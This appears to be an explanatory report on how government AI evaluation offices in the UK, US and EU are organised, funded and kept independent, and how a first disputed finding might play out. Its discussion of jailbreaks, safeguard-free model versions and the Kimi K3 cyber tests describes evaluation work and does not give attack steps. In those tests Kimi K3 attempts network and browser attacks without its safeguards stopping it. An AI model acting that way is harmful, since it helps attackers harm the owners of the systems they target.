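# AI evaluation inside a regulator: independence and the first disputed finding

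## What an AI evaluation office does and where governments have put it

An AI evaluation office is a government team that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards work. It mostly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It sends its findings to officials and often to the developer, the company that builds and releases the model. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have set up such teams since late 2023.

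Suppose one of these teams reports that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through a break-in at a power company's network. The developer objects that the testers gave the model software no ordinary customer would have. A minister who wants the developer to build data centres in the country sides with the developer. Or suppose the team reports that the model is safe to release, and outside researchers suspect the minister wanted that answer. Few outsiders can repeat the test, because the model is not on sale and the testers keep much of their method secret. So people judge the report by what they can find out, such as who pays the team, who can fire its head, and who read the report before it was published.

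A regulator here means a public body with legal power to permit, restrict, fine or order changes. A contested finding is an evaluation result that the developer, the regulator or outside experts dispute and on which a high-stakes decision depends. The question of whom the team works for is most awkward for an embedded evaluator, which is a technical team whose staff, budget or reports are controlled by the body that makes the regulatory decision or by that body's parent department.

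### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute worked before it changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The tests that needed the fewest resources were sets of questions, with a second language model grading the answers against a rubric written by specialists. In agent tests, the model got tools and a task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it had to find a hidden item in a target computer system. AISI also had experts probe models by hand (red teaming) and ran uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

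A raw score from any of these tests means little without a comparison. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, the reader needs to know how many a novice, an expert or last year's model solves. The AI Security Institute recently found that on cyber tasks, two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

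Some scores are also compared with a threshold, a level of capability at which somebody ought to act. The result of a safeguard test is closer to a judgement than a score. It describes how much skill and effort it takes to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

The results of an evaluation depend on choices the testers make. They can give the model internet access, or software that lets it manage files and query itself repeatedly. They can train it further on the subject of the test. They can also ask the developer for a version without safeguards, which AISI considered essential for measuring a model's underlying capabilities. The results also depend on how much time the testers have. AISI planned on one to two weeks for a light automated round, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most intensive one, which may be more time than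 a developer's launch date allows.

The number of attempts can change a result more than any of these. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That comes to 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Reports that the model "rarely succeeds" and "almost always succeeds" could therefore both be accurate. Which is the better guide to danger depends on whether the attacker has the patience and cheap access to try fifty times, or would be exposed by the first failure.

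A developer who calls a test unrealistic may be right, and so may a critic who thinks the testers did not push the model hard enough. AISI conceded that its tests were a long way from showing the most that a determined user could get out of a model. It also warned that testers can overstate what a model can do if they tune their setup on the same tasks they later use for the score. Its remedy was to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Because an imminent launch leaves little time for checking, AISI wrote down the method, the scoring and the expected form of the conclusions before receiving the model, though it had to leave the final prompts open. It also thought the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. All of this dates from before February 2025, and models have changed a great deal since, but this kind of testing by its nature depends on tools, tries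 and time.

### Judging a risk, deciding about it, and being independent

Risk assessment is the technical judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management is deciding what to do about it, taking costs, law and politics into account. For example, an evaluation office might find that a novice using a model completes an attack in a third of cases, which is risk assessment. Requiring the company to delay the model's release by a month is risk management, and a minister can reject the delay without disputing the figure.

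AISI described capability thresholds as levels that should trigger action, and it hoped to define in advance which results would count as crossing one. A test cannot measure how much risk is too much, so somebody has to decide, and AISI expected governments to have a large part in that decision. If the decision comes after the result, a disagreement about policy can easily be mistaken for one about science, and the evaluators get blamed for a threshold they may not have set.

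People who want to keep assessment apart from management usually ask for the evaluator to be independent, a word that covers several different conditions:

- **Formal independence** is protection written into law or a charter, such as a fixed term for the head of the office or a right to publish.
- **Actual independence** is how far the evaluator reaches and states its conclusions without interference in practice.
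- **Perceived independence** is how far outsiders believe that it did so.

A team with no legal protection may work undisturbed for years because no minister cares about its results, while a team with strong protection may still soften a report to save next year's budget. Outsiders can be wrong about either team's independence. News reports also use the word "independent" loosely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the US testing centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and noted in the same sentence that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings, and that kind of worry reduces perceived independence even if nobody ever changes a report.

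### Four places to put the office

The European Union put its evaluators inside the regulator that enforces its AI rules. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists it as the body responsible for overseeing and enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission lists AI safety as one of the office's six units. As Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, other staff in the office can demand a developer's documents, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An evaluator's finding can therefore lead to enforcement without first going to another agency. The office also has work beyond enforcement, including a unit for "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination".

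The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of government but has no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a company or stop a launch. The UK has no law aimed at frontier models, and *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), gives AISI's primary role as testing new models before and after release. Developers have less to fear from a bad result than they would if AISI were a regulator, but AISI relies on their agreement to see unreleased models. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's government has since replaced with a department for business, innovation, science and trade, as Computer Weekly reported.

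The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. (CAISI took a longer name in autumn 2026, but this report uses the old abbreviation.) The department's other bureaus both restrict and promote the industry. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls, while the department's overall mission is economic growth. CAISI also has a promotional role. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes it industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and also asks it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Yet no federal official or developer has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI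 the AI agency we need*.

The remaining option is to leave the testing to private auditors. Organisations such as METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, could already do some of this work. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditing organisations. According to Transformer, the draft would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations. A private auditor does not answer to a minister, but if the developer hires it, its income comes from the company it is judging.

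### What "well-funded" means

The public offices differ so much in size that calling any of them well-funded means little without a figure. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026. The British figures are AISI's own and date from before the government disbanded AISI's parent department. The American funding figures are for fiscal 2026 and come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and from Transformer, which also supplies the staff comparison. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the EU headcount, which the Commission gave in a reply to a member of the European Parliament some time before August 2026. For the EU, the table compares staff only.

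| Office | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million, about $89 million | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million appropriated; about $15 million with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| AI Office (EU) | – | Over 140, of whom over 40 work in the AI safety unit |

Published comparisons of the British and American offices disagree, mainly because they treat a loan to CAISI differently. Transformer gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. It counts CAISI's $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over two years. AISI's $89 million is 5.9 times that $15 million total. ABC News counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts CAISI at about one-eighth of the British budget. At the table's exchange rate the ratio would be nearer one-ninth,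 but rounding or a different rate could explain the small gap. The $15 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can spend this year, but $10 million is the better guide to what it can count on, since the loan runs out.

None of these sums covers testing alone. AISI also funds outside researchers and works on making models safer. By contrast, other parts of NIST do work related to CAISI's, and the budget text that Federal Budget IQ quotes directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement.

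Both budgets may grow. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal, Roll Call reported. NIST has separately asked for $17 million more for AI in fiscal 2027, part of it to expand CAISI. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October. That is a lump sum, so it can't be added directly to the £66 million a year. If CAISI got its full $20 million and AISI's annual budget stayed the same, AISI would have more than four times as much.

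For the EU, the relevant headcount is the safety unit's, because the other hundred or so people in the AI Office mostly do other things. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 in late July. Three days later, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. Adding 38 people to the existing unit would have roughly doubled it, but a New York Times article from late September, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), still gave about 40. All these figures therefore probably refer to much the same group of people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, four times the present unit.

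By these measures, AISI is well funded for a public testing body, CAISI is not, and the EU's safety unit is small for an office that has to enforce a law and run tests.

### Why the first contested finding matters

Outsiders who cannot check a result themselves can still look at the evaluator's record, including how often its earlier findings held up and whether it ever published something its own minister disliked. A new office has no such record, so outsiders have to judge it by its place on the organisation chart. This is a poor substitute because it shows what pressure the office could come under but not how its staff respond to pressure.

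The procedures are new as well. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requesting information is a much milder step than publishing a finding that a company rejects.

Early cases may set expectations for later ones. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks platforms that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. This is one analyst's reading of one law, and those cases were about how companies ran their platforms,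 whereas an AI case may depend on whether a test was sound.

A dispute over a test also raises questions that an office may never have had to answer. Can the developer see the draft report or demand a second run with different tools? Who decides whether to publish the report, and may the head of the team defend it in public if the minister disagrees? These are routine administrative matters when little is at stake. When a valuable product is waiting for release, any answer favours one side, and any rule officials write during the dispute will look like an attempt to settle it.

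## Why findings from inside a regulator are doubted, and the case for putting the office there anyway

The worry that officials might bend a technical finding is older than AI testing. The US National Research Council addressed it for toxic chemicals in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. In its *Recommendations* chapter, the Council warned that the "mere perception" that politics or economics influenced the science can be enough to damage an assessment's credibility. How reasonable that perception is for an AI evaluation office depends on what its parent department could do to a finding.

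### How the office's position causes doubt

The most obvious reason for doubt is a minister's control over appointments and money. If a minister chooses the head of the office and sets its budget, the head knows that an unwelcome finding could mean fewer posts next year. The head may then soften a conclusion, or choose a test less likely to produce an awkward one, without being asked. Outsiders who read a mild report can't tell whether the minister's power explains it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes a body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, judges independence only by who can remove a member and who pays them. Governments can also change what an office works on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the mandate of Britain's institute within 15 months.

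A department that controls publication can mislead the public using only accurate reports, for example by releasing three reassuring ones and withholding a fourth that is not. When it publishes nothing, readers who know it has this power will wonder why. Private evaluators face a similar problem with the companies that give them access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their labs, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten those evaluators' independence.

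Findings can also be biased when they arrive after the regulator has acted. Suppose a minister restricts a model on Monday and the full results arrive on Friday. If they support the restriction, the regulator publishes them; otherwise, someone asks the team to check them again, perhaps twice. Rechecking only the unwelcome results biases what gets published, even if every check is honest. The National Academies committee noted that agencies were less receptive to criticism once they had announced a course of action, so it wanted outside scientists to review an assessment before the announcement.

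An office that cleared a model in March also has a reason not to find in June that the model was dangerous all along, because that would mean admitting a mistake. The conflict is worse if the office helped the developer repair the safeguards it is now testing. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want any body that licenses private evaluators not to run evaluations itself. The draft US bill that would have CAISI license auditors would break that rule unless CAISI gave up testing.

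The office may depend on the developers as well as on the minister. If a company hands over its unreleased models voluntarily, the testers know that a harsh report this year may mean later or more limited access next year. Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation today depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and they cite reports of developers limiting access to model details and demanding very short turnaround times. Staff also tie the office to developers, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or could do so next. A legal power to demand models would make the office less dependent on developers for access but would not remove these career ties.

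These doubts do more harm in AI than they might elsewhere because people agree less on what a good test is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than a clinical endpoint (the outcome by which a drug trial judges a drug) or an airworthiness standard. A suspicious reader can nearly always blame a result on some choice the testers made, such as how many attempts they gave the model.

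### Suspicion from both sides

Critics suspect the office of calling a model safe because the government wants the investment, while developers suspect it of calling a model dangerous because the government wants leverage. US developers have some grounds for their suspicion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* points out that the executive branch controls antitrust enforcement and the security authorisations that determine which products agencies may buy. It cites as a precedent the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts. Two federal courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, although the Supreme Court reversed in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

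Developers also worry about money they have already spent. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* describes the hold-up problem, in which a government can change the rules after a firm has made a large investment it can't undo, and take some of the value. Investors who expect this invest less. A company with a half-built data centre may therefore see a "dangerous" finding from a minister's own testers as a bargaining move.

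*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recognizes that either governments or industry could capture an auditing system. If an office favors one side to reassure it, the other side has a good reason to disregard the office's findings, and the strength of that reason can be worked out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous, and a test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and safe models alike. The test flags 270 of the dangerous models and misses 30. It clears 630 of the 700 safe models and wrongly flags the other 70. An honest office therefore issues 660 "safe" reports, of which 30 (4.5%) are for dangerous models, and 340 "dangerous" reports, of which 270 (79%) are right.

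Now suppose someone reports 30% of the "dangerous" results, chosen at random, as "safe". This affects 102 models, of which 81 are dangerous (30% of 270) and 21 are safe (30% of 70). There are now 762 "safe" reports, and 111 of them (30 + 81) are for dangerous models, so a model reported "safe" has a 14.6% chance (111/762) of being dangerous.

If the pressure is instead to report danger, 30% of the 660 "safe" results become "dangerous" reports. Only 9 of those 198 models are dangerous. Of the 538 "dangerous" reports, 270 + 9 = 279, or 52%, are then correct.

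| Invented example | Chance of danger after a "safe" report | Chance of danger after a "dangerous" report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest office | 4.5% | 79% |
| 30% of "dangerous" results turned into "safe" | 14.6% | 79% |
| 30% of "safe" results turned into "dangerous" | 4.5% | 52% |

Slanted reports still carry some information, because they move the estimated chance of danger away from the 30% it was before any test. But a slanted "safe" verdict is more than three times as likely to be wrong as an honest one, and a slanted "dangerous" verdict is right only about half the time. The table also shows that a report that goes against the pressure keeps its full value. If everyone knows that the minister wants "safe" verdicts, a "dangerous" verdict is as reliable as one from an honest office.

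Suspicion does damage even when the office is honest. If a reader thinks the office is equally likely to be honest or to slant its findings towards "safe", then after a "safe" report that reader should, reasoning correctly, put the chance of danger at (30 + 111)/(660 + 762), or 9.9%. That is more than twice the 4.5% (30/660) that is warranted when the office is honest.

In practice, officials would be selective about which findings they put pressure on. The damage is smaller than in the example if they target only borderline results, many of which are false alarms anyway, but it could be larger if they protect the most valuable models, which may also be the most capable.

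### Why more money does not cure this

A bigger budget reduces honest error by paying for longer tests, better tools and more experienced staff. Suppose it eliminates honest error, so that the test flags all 300 dangerous models and no others. If the office slants 30% of those 300 results, it issues 790 "safe" reports, 90 of them about dangerous models. The chance that a model reported "safe" is dangerous is then 11.4%, more than twice the 4.5% from an honest office with the mediocre test.

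Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish a lack of capacity, which more resources can fix, from a "control gap", in which evaluators take part in the work but have no authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuity. More resources on the same terms do not close that gap. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. They also looked at three joint exercises by national AI institutes, and found no record of Kenya's institute running a model, though it wrote tasks and translated test data. The projects were much smaller than a national testing office, so they are only suggestive here. But a minister who can withdraw the office's budget has the same kind of power as a cloud provider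 who can withdraw a project's credits.

More money can even make things worse if it leaves one office far better equipped than everyone else, because then nobody outside can contradict it, and whoever controls the office controls what the public learns about a model. Britain's institute has come close to that position at least once. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the institute was the only non-American body given access to judge the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it published an evaluation within a week.

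Politicians also have more reason to want a say in who runs an office like that. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *Between politicization and independence*, analysed top appointments at more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Legal independence makes it harder for politicians to interfere with an agency, but it also gives them a stronger incentive to put a like-minded person in charge. In scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, Ennser-Jedenastik explained that governments had responded to their loss of control by choosing more candidates with party ties for the top posts. The study measured legal autonomy, not budgets, so extending it to money is an inference. The logic seems to carry over, though, because politicians have more to gain from choosing the head of an office whose findings carry more weight.

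Money does help with staff. Testers who earn a decent salary in government have less reason to keep a future employer happy.

### The case for putting the office inside

The best argument for putting the office inside a regulator is that a regulator can have a legal right to documents, logs and the model itself, and can punish a refusal. An outside tester sees only what the company chooses to show, for as long as the company allows. A developer who expects a bad result can decline an outside test, and the public may never learn there was a problem.

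Evaluators who work next to the decision-makers also run more useful tests. A regulator choosing between a month's delay and a ban on one feature needs to know what each would achieve, and testers in another organisation may measure something else. The Red Book's chapter on *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* argued, in the case of chemicals, that officials think of new options as they go along and so keep returning to their specialists with new questions. Direct contact also lets the specialists explain how uncertain a number is before officials base a rule on it.

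Speed matters because a model may go on sale in two weeks. The National Academies committee expected any outside assessment body to struggle with even generous deadlines, and one of the bills it examined allowed 90 days. An agency that outsources all its science may also lose the ability to understand the results. That would be a serious loss in AI, where regulators can require evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design the criteria, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). An in-house team is one way to get that expertise.

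Some tests need a secure site, either because the model would be valuable to a thief or because the task involves weapons. Governments have such sites, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions evaluating models on US government hardware in secure facilities.

An embedded office is also easier to hold accountable. A finding that keeps a product off the market affects jobs and investment, and in a democracy somebody whom voters can remove should answer for it. A fully independent office would influence the decision to block a product without being responsible for it. Jasanoff (2013), in *Watching the Watchers*, asked who holds science advisers to account for the integrity of their advice. For an embedded team, it is clearly the minister, and through the minister the legislature.

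Evaluators outside a regulator have their own conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one could go to another. Private AI auditors would face the same temptation to give favorable results if developers chose and paid them.

Some of these advantages don't require putting the office inside a regulator. A legislature could give a separate testing body the right to demand models, and a government can lend it secure sites. Britain's institute got access to Claude Mythos without any regulatory powers. Daily contact with the decision-makers and expertise inside the agency are much harder to get when the testers work elsewhere, so they are the stronger reasons for putting the office inside the regulator.

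### What the Red Book advised

Congress ordered the Red Book study after years of disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. One bill, H.R. 638, would have let parties refer scientific disputes to a central panel of 15 full-time scientists, whose ruling could bind the agency. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, preferred a part-time panel that would only advise. Both proposals were based on the assumption that moving the science out of the agencies would improve it.

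The National Research Council's committee compared arrangements at four agencies, mostly in the 1970s, and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another". It advised against moving assessment out of the agencies. To keep assessment and management distinct in the agencies' reasoning, it recommended a written assessment for each important decision, outside scientific review, and guidelines that settled recurring judgement calls in advance.

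Some of the committee's cases show why an organisation chart is a poor guide to how assessment works in practice. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the standards, but it was so short of staff that the same people did both. A separate federal institute also assessed workplace hazards for OSHA, and the committee saw drawbacks in that distance, including less contact and more delay. For formaldehyde, a separate panel of government scientists, some of them from the regulatory agencies, produced a joint assessment that other scientists accepted, but the agencies still regulated the chemical differently. The committee didn't think a shared assessment should settle the policy.

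This evidence is weaker than the book's reputation might suggest. The committee said the agencies were hard to compare and that predicting the effects of a reorganisation was "unavoidably judgmental". Its members relied heavily on their own experience. Finding no clear difference in such a comparison doesn't show that structure is irrelevant. One of the four agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, also funded the study, though Congress had directed it to. Even so, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, credits the book with shaping its practice ever since.

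### Who decides what counts as science

The Red Book's advice depends on telling assessment apart from management, which the committee knew was only partly possible. Assessors often had to estimate the effect of a small dose from experiments with large ones, and the data did not determine which mathematical curve to use. A cautious choice made a chemical look more dangerous. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and admitted that no reorganisation could separate them from the science. An AI tester makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to allow a model one attempt or fifty.

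Sheila Jasanoff studies how governments use science. According to the abstract of Jasanoff's *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, opponents take a scientific claim apart during rule-making and expose its weak points, and the regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case. Scientists, officials and interest groups all try to define where science ends and policy begins, because whoever wins gains the right to interpret the evidence. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff summarises a central idea of the book *The Fifth Branch*, that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy.

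On Jasanoff's account, a dispute over an AI test is partly about who should decide it. Suppose a developer objects that the testers gave its model tools no ordinary customer would have. If that is a technical flaw, engineers should settle it, and the developer employs many of the best. If it is a judgement about which attackers the public needs protection from, the minister should decide. The evaluators will want to call it part of their method. Each description is defensible and favours the person who offers it. This implies that a rule such as "the office handles the science" will not end the argument. It doesn't imply that the result is arbitrary, because whether the model completes the attack with those tools is a matter of fact.

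### Does legal protection change behaviour?

Political scientists have tested this on ordinary regulators, such as those for telecoms, finance and competition. Gilardi built an index that scores what an agency's founding rules say about matters such as how long its head serves, who can dismiss the head and where the budget comes from. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared such scores with a measure of independence in practice, which drew on signs such as partisan nominations, political influence on the budget, and people moving between politics and the agency. For 16 European regulators, the best-fitting line was:

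actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The estimated slope of 0.37 has a standard error of 0.43, so the true slope could easily be zero. Formal independence explained only 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and the reverse was true of the Dutch telecoms regulator.

Legal protection may still make agencies more independent. With only 16 agencies, the same data are also compatible with a slope of 1, which would be a strong effect. All 16 had some formal independence, so the comparison is weak evidence about an office that has none. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of agency chief executives as a proxy for actual independence and found that legal protection did matter.

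Independence may also improve the work itself. Hanretty and Koop (2017), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, found that formal independence had a positive effect on the quality of competition authorities' work in 30 countries. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that such authorities' independence had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. These results are compatible, because a competition authority can do better work without changing a country's inflation rate. The study of work quality is the closer comparison for an evaluation office.

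Public belief in a regulator's findings may depend on more than its independence from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti describe a study of newspaper coverage of the British and Swiss competition authorities. Both were independent of politicians in practice, but the press portrayed only the British one as credible. The Swiss case suggested that an agency must also seem independent of the industry it regulates. Two cases can't establish much, but an AI office that relies on developers for models and staff should probably worry as much about seeming independent of them as about its independence from its minister.

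Legal protection can also be temporary. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) describes politicians who created independent regulators and then publicly questioned their powers when controversies arose in sensitive fields. The first disputed finding is that kind of controversy, and it will probably come early in the office's life. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians in practice, and Britain's AI institute is only three years old.

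## The United States: a small testing centre inside the Commerce Department

The US testing centre has no basis in statute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which came out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director in February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The Commerce Department later added Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. All of this rested on a presidential order and voluntary agreements, so the next president could rename, redirect or close the institute without asking Congress.

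The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its focus. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) dates the announcement to June 3, 2025. In a Commerce Department statement, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models, look for backdoors in those of US adversaries, and follow international competition. The centre continued to test models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

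### The chain of command

On paper, CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce secretary. The secretary also oversees the export-control bureau. In his statement, Lutnick said he expected CAISI to coordinate with that bureau regularly. CAISI is therefore an embedded evaluator, even though NIST can't ban or fine anything. This mattered little until June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

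A layer of management can protect testers as well as put pressure on them. NIST's reputation depends on accurate measurement, so its director has a reason to refuse a request to distort a result. Since July 2026, however, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director. He may have more influence in the department than a separate centre head would, but the arrangement leaves one fewer person who could object, and Raman also has to run NIST, a large laboratory.

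### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was the first of the centre's two directors in 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on April 23 that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but then chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. Transformer later reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job.

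Four days is too short to publish a finding, so the administration can't have been objecting to one. It could reasonably have worried about a director testing a former employer's models. But if it acted out of hostility to Anthropic, the next director had reason to think that signing a favourable result for the company might be held against them.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* noted that Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on July 21 that a Commerce Department official called the appointment interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. On November 8 the centre still had no permanent head. If the official was right, Burns was the only director since the spring who was meant to be permanent.

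### The May agreements

Between those two departures, CAISI expanded its access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on May 5 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test models before release and study them afterwards. Axios reported that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated and were still in effect.

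According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section describing these three agreements from its website without giving a reason, according to Transformer. The testing seems to have continued. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that its work on frontier models was going on as before. But removing the description made it harder for outsiders to see the terms on which the companies had given CAISI access.

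### The June 2 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the rest of the order as a push for cybersecurity standards, evaluation frameworks and stronger defences for government networks.

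The order gave the main testing job to other agencies. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments.

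Gizmodo reported that CAISI had been doing much the same work, and that some officials complained that the order assigned that work to a new group. Two weeks later, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, openness to outside interests and contradictory impulses on regulation undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

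### What the publication halt covered

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Later accounts were broader; an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November said the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

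That is too broad, as the centre's publications since May show:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| June 9 | *Wall Street Journal reports the pause* | |
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's institute | Chinese model, cyber tests only |
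| November 24 | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Methods, no particular model |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The 21-page document is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released its summary nine days later.

The second report after the pause, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the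 Chrome browser. The American models managed the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

After June the centre still published assessments of Chinese models, including results for American models as a comparison, but it seems to have published no report whose subject is an American model. A list of AI news from NIST in early December shows no model assessment later than that of Kimi K3. However, the list also leaves out GLM-5.2, so a report could exist without appearing there.

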